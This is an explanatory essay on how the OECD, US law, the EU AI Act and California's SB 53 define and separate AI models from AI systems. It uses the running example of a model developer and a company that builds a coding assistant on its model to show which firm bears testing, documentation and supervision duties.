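# The legal distinction between an AI model and an AI system

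## What a model is, what a system is, and where the legal wording began

An AI model is a set of trained parameters together with the architecture that uses them to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models joined to an interface and other components, so that the whole can take input from an environment and act on it. GPT-3.5, for instance, was a model, and ChatGPT was the system OpenAI built around it. Lawmakers who assign duties to one or the other have to distinguish the two terms, though people often use them interchangeably. The European Union's AI Act places different duties on companies that supply general-purpose models and companies that supply systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most capable AI, apply to developers based on the amount of computation used to train their models. Several bills in the US Congress would replace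 state rules with federal ones, and they too must define what they regulate. Where a law draws the line between model and system can therefore determine which of two companies must test, document and report, and about what.

### The parts of a coding assistant

Suppose that Company A trains a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The training takes 2×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers stored in a computer's form of scientific notation. Engineers call this total the training compute. In *Lineage Entries*, a set of commentaries on legal definitions of AI, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues observe that regulators like this measure partly because the developer knows the figure. Lenhart and colleagues doubt how well it tracks what a model can do. Company A's total is twice the threshold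 of 10^26 operations that California's legislature set for a "frontier model". Company B then licenses the model, builds a coding assistant on it and sells the assistant under its own name.

Most of what Company A hands over is numbers called weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. The weights can do nothing without an architecture, which here means the full specification of which operations apply to which weights and in what order. Running the network also produces activations, which are intermediate results that disappear once the calculation is over. Engineers speak of "model activations", but these belong to a particular run and nobody ships them to a customer.

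Company B first fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on narrower material, here computer code. It can adjust all the weights, or it can use a cheaper method such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves Company A's weights frozen and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that modifies their effect. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of how official and academic texts use the two terms, counts the adapter as part of the model because it holds trained parameters and is useless without the rest of the model.

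Nothing else that Company B does changes the weights. It writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that its software places before each user's message. It sets up a document store with manuals and the customer's own code. When a programmer asks a question, the software searches the store and copies the relevant passages into the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Company B also supplies tools, such as functions that edit a file or run a test. The model can only produce text that requests such an action; the surrounding software, or scaffolding, carries it out and returns the result to the model. Settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of the next word, are also separate from the weights. An output filter checks the text before the programmer sees it and blocks, for example, working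 malware. The last part is the interface, perhaps a panel inside a code editor.

The filter may be a simple list of forbidden patterns, or it may be a second, smaller neural network that Company B has trained to recognise malware. In the second case, the assistant contains two models, and a legal text that refers to "the model" is ambiguous.

### Why a law might attach to one or the other

Company A chose the training data and holds the original weights. Before any product exists, it can test the model's general capabilities, such as writing attack code, and a repair at that stage reaches every product later built on the repaired version. But Company A does not know what Company B's tools permit. A command to delete a directory is only text in a chat window, while Company B's assistant may run it.

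Company B, by contrast, knows what the assistant is for, can test it on the actual job with its tools switched on, and can tighten the prompt or withdraw a tool within hours. But it normally cannot see Company A's training data, and fine-tuning is a clumsy way to remove something that the original training put in. Sun and colleagues argue that the legal distinction is worth drawing to the extent that it matches real stages of production, handled by actors with different capacities to foresee and reduce risk. The distinction matters much less if one firm both trains the model and sells the assistant.

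In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content came from the model they had integrated. The court and the prosecution focused on what the developers had added, including changes to the system prompts, safety settings and interaction design. Under the court's reasoning, the model's ability to write sexual content did not excuse developers who had set up the rest of the product to elicit it. The developers appealed.

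In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, a system, in part because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for processing the personal data used in training. That data had already shaped the model's weights. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and ways for users to exercise their rights, but it did not publicly say whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from earlier training. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million. Because OpenAI had made both the model and the service, the authority was dealing with the company that had trained the model. If Company B had been running the service on Company A's model, an order to correct the training would have gone to a company that could not carry it out.

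Sun and colleagues add the litigation over Clearview AI, a US company that sells facial recognition. A settlement in the United States restricted access to its database of faceprints but let the company keep selling the recognition algorithm, which in effect separated the model from the rest of the product. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia held that the stored faceprints were themselves biometric data, and the company could not continue operating there. This example is weaker than the other two because, as the reviewers concede, differences in privacy law account for most of the divergence, and the regulators might have disagreed just as much with perfect definitions of model and system.

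Developers' document titles are a poor guide to whether a document describes a model or a system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document covers product-level safety filtering.

### How "model" changed its meaning

Official texts contain many definitions of an AI system but relatively few of an AI model. Sun and colleagues manually collected more than 80 official definitions published up to October 2025 by governments, intergovernmental organisations, standards bodies and NGOs. They also screened 896 academic papers from three databases, dating from 2012 onwards, and kept 37. The two searches yielded 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

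The ratio is rough. The reviewers did not remove definitions that turned up in both searches, and many entries that look independent repeat or paraphrase an earlier text, so fewer than 83 of the definitions are independent. The academic search covered only English, which leaves the corpus, in the reviewers' description, predominantly Eurocentric. Paywalls kept them from reading some standards in full, including ISO's, so they worked from previews and from excerpts in other sources. Such a search probably also overstates the influence of bodies that publish freely in English, including the one to which the reviewers trace most later definitions. For the main EU and US texts, however, the line of descent does not depend on the count, because it is visible in the wording and, in some cases, the drafters acknowledged it.

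The legal wording traces back to a textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its central idea is the agent, which perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, an abstract rule that maps everything the agent has perceived to an action, from the agent program, the software that implements the rule on a physical machine. In the 2009 edition, "model" has a narrower meaning: knowledge of how the world works, which only some agents have. An agent with such a model can work out that food in a closed fridge is going off without seeing it. The model predicts what will happen, or what would happen if the agent took a particular action. Another part of the agent chooses the action.

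The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took up this picture through an expert group, whose 2019 paper informed the AI principles that the OECD Council adopted on 22 May of that year. In the group's account, an AI system perceives environments, abstracts these perceptions into models, and uses its interpretation of the models to formulate options for outcomes. The group defined a model as an "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment". It used a separate term, "operational logic", for the part that turns input from sensors into output for actuators, which is close to Russell and Norvig's agent function. The group thus still had separate terms for the model and the operational logic, but it had already blurred the distinction a little by writing as though every system had a model and by calling the model the core of the system.

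In February 2022 the OECD launched a framework for classifying AI systems. *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), the slides for the launch, still showed the three steps from 2019. The framework contained the OECD's first formal definition of "AI model", which kept the old sense of a representation of the system's context or environment. But the accompanying diagram departed from that sense by putting "AI model" where "operational logic" had been, with inputs from the environment running straight into it. The OECD explained that it had combined some elements, such as perceiving and data input, for simplicity.

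The framework's drafters also wrote that a model "interacts with" environments. Sun and colleagues reject this, and they seem right, because a game-playing network computes a probability for each possible move and other software makes the move. They also argue more broadly that the OECD had merged the model with the operational logic. Their evidence from 2022 is largely the position of a label in a drawing, which could be careless drafting, but in 2024 the change appeared in the wording itself.

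The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published their own vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989:2022. It describes an AI system as an "engineered system", a phrase that also opens the definition in a Senate bill of the 118th U.S. Congress. It defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of almost anything, from a process to a set of data. That definition comes from older standards that were not specific to AI, and "AI model" takes its meaning from the entries for "AI" and "model" combined. The vocabulary separately defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data, so it uses "model" both for a representation and for something that produces outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology drew on the ISO/IEC vocabulary and the OECD's 2019 text to define an AI system in its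 2023 risk management framework.

OECD countries approved a revised definition of "AI system" in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. The revision removed the condition that humans define the objectives, added "content" to the list of outputs, and made inference central to the definition, so that a system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The memorandum also gives a working description of a model as a "core component of an AI system" used to make inferences from inputs and so produce outputs. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post presenting the memorandum, states that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist".

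Several of those interpretations appear in the memorandum. Besides describing a model as a core component of a system, it quotes ISO's definition of a model as a representation, mentions models that predict how an environment will change, and counts input-output functions such as decision trees and neural networks as models. It also covers model-free reinforcement learning, which the 2019 text could not accommodate. In this method, a program learns by trial and reward which action to take, without building a picture of the world. The result is a policy, which maps situations to actions, or a Q-function, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Such a program has no model in the older sense, hence the name, but the memorandum extends the word to cover the policy and the Q-function. The "model" can therefore be the part of an agent that chooses actions, or a part that only makes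 forecasts while another part chooses.

Sun and colleagues set the texts against one another, sense by sense:

| Does "model" cover this? | Russell and Norvig, 2009 | OECD 2019 | OECD 2022, text | OECD 2022, diagram | OECD 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A representation of the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A core component of the system | Only in some agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
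| The mapping from the system's input to its output | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| The policy of a model-free agent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The meaning of "model" changed with the technology. Researchers first proposed neural networks as models of neurons in the brain, and the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, came out of work on modelling language. After its first round of training, a network is still a model of the text it learned from. Fine-tuning makes it a better assistant but a less accurate representation of that text, if only because it produces less of the offensive material. Nobody in the industry considers it less of a model as a result, so the newer meaning describes current usage better than the older one. The OECD had good reason to move towards the newer meaning, but it caused a problem by keeping the earlier ones as well.

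The loose definition did little harm for the OECD's own purposes, because its recommendation is not binding and a loose definition helps many governments agree on one text. The OECD also warned, in its post on the revised definition, that the definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility", and that those who apply it may need further criteria to fit it to a context. A statute that assigns duties needs those criteria from the start.

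Which parts of Company B's product count as the model depends on the definition. If a model is whatever produces the inferences, it is Company A's network as Company B has fine-tuned it. If it is the mapping from the system's input to its output, as in the 2022 diagram, then the system prompt, the retrieval step and the filter all help determine it, and Company B contributes to nearly every part of the "model". If a model is an actionable representation of part of the environment, which people may build from expert knowledge as well as from data, a lawyer could argue that the indexed store of the customer's code is one. That last reading would surprise any engineer, but the 2019 wording allows it, and that wording had entered American law by 2022.

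### The wording in American and European law

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a larger statute. Its definition of "artificial intelligence" is in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The term means "a machine-based system" that works towards human-defined objectives and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". Such systems perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and then "use model inference to formulate options for information or action".

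The opening sentence matches the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system almost word for word, and the steps that follow are those of the expert group. But Congress used this description of a system to define artificial intelligence itself. The OECD had decided at the outset to define only "AI system", because a system is more tangible and more useful to policymakers. The section does not define a model. It mentions models only as things that a system makes from its perceptions, which is the sense in which Russell and Norvig used the word. California's legislature later defined a model in wording that the OECD had written for systems.

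For a time, the federal executive defined the two separately. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the statute. It defines an "AI model" as "a component of an information system" that implements AI technology, turning inputs into outputs by statistical, computational or machine-learning methods. It defines an "AI system" as any data system, program, device or tool that works "in whole or in part using AI".

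The order thus used "model" in the newer sense, the component that produces the outputs, some months before the OECD's memorandum appeared. Its other definitions are consistent with that sense. It defines "model weight", in the text reprinted beneath the statute in the U.S. Code, as a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps to determine its outputs. The order also created a category of "dual-use foundation model" for large, general models that could do serious damage to security or public health. A model belongs in the category even if users receive it with technical safeguards against the dangerous capabilities, so Company A could not have taken its network out of the category by putting a filter around it.

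Most of the running example is easy to classify under these definitions. Company A's network is an AI model before and after the fine-tuning, and the coding assistant is an AI system. But the definitions have problems. "AI system" is broad enough to include any software that contains even a little AI. A file of weights that nobody has yet installed is not obviously a "component" of any information system, although a regulator concerned with theft or dangerous capabilities might most want to regulate it in that state. And since the order already defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system, a model is a component that implements the technology of a system, which is at best a roundabout way to distinguish the two.

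The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, reused the definitions of AI and AI model in the *Glossary* for its report on AI accountability. The next administration revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the statutory definition remained in force. Under that definition, artificial intelligence is a system, and a model is something the system makes as it operates.

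The EU and the OECD borrowed from each other in defining an AI system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal adapted the OECD's 2019 definition. The OECD then revised that definition, partly to support alignment with the rules being negotiated in the EU, and the final AI Act of 2024 moved towards the revised wording of a "machine-based system" that "infers" from input how to generate outputs. The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63), which Lenhart and colleagues reproduce in full, defines such a model as "an AI model" that displays "significant generality". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* points out, in the abstract of its version for the machine learning conference ICML, that the Act does not define "AI model", the term on which this definition depends. An official who applied Article 3 to Company B would learn that a general-purpose model has to be able to perform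 a wide range of tasks, but not whether the LoRA adapter, or the small network that Company B trained to catch malware, is part of the model.

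## The EU AI Act: separate duties for models and systems

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use. It would have imposed heavy duties on software that ranks job applicants and hardly any on spam filters. A language model that hundreds of companies can use for hundreds of purposes did not fit this scheme, because its maker may have no particular use in mind. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the initial draft did not include general-purpose models, and links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

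The Council and the European Parliament, which had to agree on the law, chose different things to regulate. The Council, made up of member state governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It added a category of "general purpose AI system", meaning a system whose provider intends it for generally applicable functions such as recognising speech, translating or answering questions. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and added duties for a "foundation model". Its definition began with "an AI system model", a phrase that conflates models with systems, and required the model to be trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks.

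Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. They combined the Council's "general-purpose" with Parliament's "model" to form the term "general-purpose AI model", and wrote a separate chapter of duties for such models. They kept the 2021 categories for systems alongside this chapter. According to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024.

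### The definitions

Article 3(1) defines an AI system by its ability to infer outputs from input, much as the OECD's revised text does. The definition does not mention models, and it can cover systems that contain no trained model, such as expert systems, which follow rules written by people.

Besides generality, Article 3(63) requires that a general-purpose AI model can become part of many downstream systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce the definition, which applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Company A therefore could not avoid the category by advertising its network only as a tool for programmers. Models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market are exempt.

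Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. Company B's assistant probably qualifies if it will also draft emails and explain tax rules when a user asks. If Company B had restricted it to converting files between database formats, it would be an ordinary AI system built on a general-purpose model. The classification has little legal effect because few of the Act's duties apply specifically to general-purpose AI systems.

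The Act does not define "AI model" itself, so JD Supra's guide *Zooming in on AI* suggests deriving a rough definition from Recital 97. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and help courts interpret them. Under Recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems.

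This makes clear that a file of weights on a server is not a system and that Company B's finished assistant is one. But the recital only gives an example of what someone must add to a model to make a system. It does not specify where the model ends, so it leaves open whether the adapter or the system prompt is part of the model. Application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the maker's servers, also make the distinction harder to draw. Recital 97 lists them among the ways to place a model on the market, but a company that sells API access often runs filters on the same servers, so its customers reach a model with other components around it. An API is not a user interface, but the recital mentions a user interface only as an example, so the lack of one does not settle whether the product is a system.

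The European Commission reads "model" broadly. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that the boundaries of a model are hard to draw because a provider may distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it), quantise it (store the weights with less precision) or merge its weights with others. The Commission therefore treats a model as beginning with the large pre-training run, the main training on a very large body of data. Anything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. Company A's raw network, its chat version and a compressed version for phones would legally be one model, even though each has different weights.

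A different rule applies when another company, Company B, changes the model. It becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes are significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

### Two sets of duties

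The duties for systems depend mainly on what the system is for, while those for models depend on how general and capable the model is.

| Regulated object | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI systems (Article 5) | A listed practice, such as harmful manipulation | Nobody may market the system for the practice or use it that way | 2 February 2025; two newer bans from 2 December 2026 |
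| High-risk AI systems (Chapter III) | A sensitive use listed in Annex III, or a safety function in a product covered by Annex I | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI systems with transparency duties (Article 50) | Contact with people, or synthetic content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking output so that machines can detect it | 2 August 2026; marking by 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
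| General-purpose AI models (Articles 53 and 54) | Significant generality | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content, an EU representative for foreign providers | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| General-purpose AI models with systemic risk (Articles 51, 52 and 55) | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, or a Commission decision | Notification, model evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | As for other general-purpose models |

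Some of these duties have exceptions. For instance, the provider of an open-source model without systemic risk doesn't have to prepare technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the content used for training.

Company A falls into both rows for models. Company B's assistant falls only into the row for transparency, because writing code is not among the sensitive uses in Annex III. If Company B added a feature that scored programmers on their work and sent the results to their employer, the assistant would become a high-risk system, because Annex III covers the evaluation of workers. This would happen without any change to the model's weights, and Company A's duties would stay the same.

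The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to set the two later dates for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The EU's legislators said they delayed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. They did not delay the duties for models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. For at least sixteen months, therefore, the Act's detailed safety duties apply to companies like A, while a company that builds a high-risk product on the same model must follow only the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

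The amending regulation also uses "model" to mean a product line, as with cars. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Under Recital 39, this grace period covers further units of the same "type and model of AI system". A company could replace the trained network inside its product but keep the product's name. The grace period would then continue only if the replacement did not significantly change the system's design.

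### The thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 operations

The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which a company cannot simply look up. The European Commission considered it unfeasible to list the tasks such a model must perform, so it chose an indicator that developers can check. A model should count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

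The figure builds on Recital 98 of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so one number can stand for both. On a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A model with a billion parameters then reaches the threshold after

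10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. That is a lot of text for so small a model, and a developer who used less would stay below the line. The Commission changed the value after a public consultation, having decided that the small models of academic groups and research non-profits were a poor guide to what the Act should cover.

The compute threshold is not conclusive. A network that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, because it can do just one kind of task. A network below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The small network that Company B trained to recognise malware meets none of the criteria. Engineers would call it a model, but the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not apply to it, and the Act regulates it only as part of Company B's system.

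The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Company A's model, at 2×10^26, is at twenty times that threshold and two thousand times the lower one.

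Company A must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will do so. Because large training runs are planned in advance, under the guidelines a developer should estimate the total compute before pre-training begins. Company A may contest the classification in its notification, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is weaker than the compute suggests, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The level of capability that counts as "the most advanced models" changes over time, and the Commission can adjust the thresholds through secondary legislation.

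The Commission will not accept Company A's safeguards, whether existing or planned, as a reason to find that its model poses no systemic risk. A filter can help Company A meet its duty to reduce the risk, but the model remains classified as one with systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order treated safeguards the same way. This makes sense because thieves might copy the weights without the filter, and a licensee might leave it out.

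### One maker or two

Suppose Company A also sells its own chat product. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system on the market has placed the model on the market too. The duties for models then apply in addition to those for systems. The recital makes an exception for some purely internal uses. Without this rule, a company could avoid the chapter on models by never offering its model separately.

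If Company A instead supplies the model to Company B within the EU, Company A is the provider of the model and Company B is the provider of the assistant.

A model may first reach the EU inside another company's product. For example, Company A might deliver its model to Company B in the United States, and Company B might then start selling an assistant built on it in Germany. The European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the assistant is. Company A counts as the model's provider, even though it has sold nothing in Europe, unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, Company B becomes the provider of both the model and the assistant.

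This closes a loophole, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the model. But it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(3), which defines the provider of a model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark, whereas Company B only licensed Company A's network. Company B would also have to document training that it did not carry out and may know little about, and, because the model is so large, take on the duties for systemic risk. One sentence in Company A's licence could therefore make it practically impossible to sell the assistant in the EU, which may be what the Commission intends. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

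Since July 2026, the same facts have also determined who supervises the product. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has always had exclusive power over general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. Article 75(1) made an exception where one provider had developed both the model and the system. Its original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office only "powers to monitor and supervise" such systems.

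The amended article makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for them. It also extends the rule to cases where the model's and the system's developers belong to the same undertaking, the EU's term for an economic unit such as a corporate group. A company can therefore no longer change its supervisor by moving its chatbot to a subsidiary. National authorities still supervise several sensitive areas, including AI in products that Annex I covers, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, banking and the courts. The AI Office also takes over supervision of systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose fines.

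The AI Office therefore supervises Company A's chat product. A national authority supervises Company B's assistant, which runs on the same model and may compete for the same customers, while the Commission still supervises the model itself. If Company A bought Company B, supervision of the assistant would move to the AI Office even if the software stayed the same. This arrangement makes practical sense because an office that already holds Company A's technical documentation can examine the model and the product together. A national authority that suspects a fault in the model can ask the AI Office to obtain information for it, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, but it has no power of its own over Company A's duties as the model's provider.

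### Where the two sets of duties overlap

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", but the criteria for finding one are less strictly about the model. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk on the basis of Annex XIII. The annex lists parameters, training data and compute, but also the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can access and its number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The number of users is not a property of the model's weights, and a model can access tools only where someone has written software to provide that access.

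This hardly matters for Company A, because its compute already triggers the presumption. But suppose it had used 5×10^24 operations, half the threshold, and Company B then connected the model to a web browser and a command line. Annex XIII does not specify whose tools count. They might be the tools Company A trained the model to call, the ones it offers with its API, or the ones Company B adds. On the last reading, Company B's design could help push Company A's model into the stricter class. The guidelines suggest a more workable reading, based on the tool use Company A could foresee. They advise a provider that contests its classification to report, among other things, the "expected tool use" of its model.

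Tools also matter after a model has been classified as having systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply with their duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Measure 5.1 of its safety and security chapter gives examples of ways to reduce systemic risk. Some change the model itself, such as cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. Others, such as filtering inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted users, do not change the weights. Point 7 concerns safe "ecosystems" of AI agents, with ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, which extend well beyond a single neural network.

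Company A can therefore meet part of its duty for the model with system components. That works while Company A hosts the model and every request passes through its servers. If it hands over the weights, as it does to Company B in the running example, the filter on those servers does not protect the assistant's users. Company A would then have to rely on changes to the model or on the terms of its licence.

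Some duties for systems, conversely, also concern the models inside them. Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system that depends on trained models must develop it with training data that meet quality criteria. If Company B sold the version that scores programmers, it would have this duty even though Company A had chosen most of the training data. The duty to mark synthetic content also applies to providers of systems. But Recital 133, in the text of the Act issued by the Council of the European Union, allows for techniques "at the level of the AI model", so the maker of a model can build in a watermark that its customers would otherwise have to add.

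Some of these overlaps make sense. Marking is cheaper if one company does it for everyone downstream, and it would be odd to forbid Company A to count an effective filter as a safeguard. But the overlaps show that the Act separates the companies that hold the duties more clearly than it separates the models and systems those duties cover.

### The ban on nudification apps

The newest prohibitions in Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, mix models and systems within a single provision. They concern what people usually call nudification apps. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both prohibit marketing or using "an AI system" in this way.

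A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities", without significant technical modification, and the provider has failed to take reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. This list includes features of the model (training and architecture) and of the product (user-facing functionalities). A person or company that uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

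Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation lists a broad range of possible safeguards. They include data cleaning and refusal training, which shape the weights, as well as guardrails on prompts, filters on outputs, restrictions on use and procedures for handling complaints. Under the recital, the ban should not keep providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, but they may not put a system on the market that produces the prohibited material and lacks adequate safeguards.

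The ban therefore applies to systems and treats the model as part of the system. If Company B sold an image editor built on another firm's model, it could not defend itself by saying that the other firm had trained the model. The Shanghai court reasoned similarly in the AlienChat case. But Company B could comply without changing the model's weights if its filters were good enough.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a company that publishes only the weights of an image model. Under the reasoning in Recital 97, bare weights are not an AI system, so the ban would not apply to their release, and the first company to add an interface would be the one at risk. Yet Recital 12 mentions open-source releases when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, which suggests that the drafters expected the ban to cover at least some of them. They may have had in mind releases that include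 working software and an interface. A ban that named "AI systems or models" would have removed the doubt, but it would also have made model developers responsible for products they had never seen.

### Agents

An AI agent takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it over several steps. Company B's assistant acts as an agent when it reads an error message, edits a file, runs a test and tries again. The Act does not define the term, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose model and will usually have an interface, which makes it an AI system. The existing definitions are therefore "sufficient to cover AI agents", and the rules for models and for systems both apply.

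Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy, took a slightly different position on 16 April 2026. She placed agents mainly under general-purpose AI systems, together with the transparency rules for generative AI, and the AI Office was still assessing the new risks, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Act attaches few duties specifically to general-purpose AI systems. An earlier answer from Virkkunen to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had raised questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems, according to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

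The doubt about whether agents meet the definition looks weak. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent that edits files fits that description better than a spam filter does. The 2026 amendments also treat agents as systems. They added an annex of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk products, and it lists "Agentic AI" as a type of AI system. But the classification is untidy, because that entry is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", and another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, which include most agents.

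The argument that the Act covers agents well depends on its having rules for both models and systems. Company A must assess its model for systemic risks throughout its life, and the Code of Practice directs the company to consider autonomous capabilities and agentic use. Company B must not build an agent that manipulates people in prohibited ways, must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and must meet all the high-risk duties if it offers the agent for a sensitive use. On this view, a third category for agents would add little protection and create another legal boundary to dispute.

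But both sets of rules can apply to a product and still not cover a harm it causes. Suppose the assistant misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's live database. That is a disaster for the customer but far too small to be a systemic risk, so Company A's duties under Article 55 are not directed at it. The assistant is not a high-risk system, so the Act does not require Company B to test for such accidents or keep a human in control. The transparency rules require only that the programmer know the assistant is an AI, which is already clear to the programmer. The argument that legislators deliberately left most software, including coding tools, to contracts and liability law is fair for a tool that suggests lines of code. It is weaker for one that can act on a company's live systems, because Annex III classifies products by field of use and makes no separate allowance for how much they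 can do unsupervised.

If thousands of copies of the assistant could find and exploit security holes on their own, the risk might well be systemic, and Company A would have to assess it. To do so, Company A would need to know which tools Company B has connected and what permissions they carry. But the Act mostly requires the maker of a model to inform the companies that build on it, not the reverse. Company A can ask for the details in its contract with Company B. A provider that publishes its model openly has no such contract with the strangers who download it, but it still has the duties for systemic risk.

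The European Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary. The AI Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including help evaluating the safety and security of agents.

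## California and New York: a model defined in words written for systems

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models without defining "AI model". California's SB 53 also regulates models and does define the term, but its definition describes a model as "an engineered or machine-based system". New York's legislature has since adopted the same words in its own regulation of models.

### The chain of definitions in SB 53

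Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Who has duties under it depends on a chain of definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces.

An "artificial intelligence model" is an engineered or machine-based system "that varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". A "foundation model" is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting the developer's own later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train such a model, and has used or intends to use at least that much computing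 power. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", and has further duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

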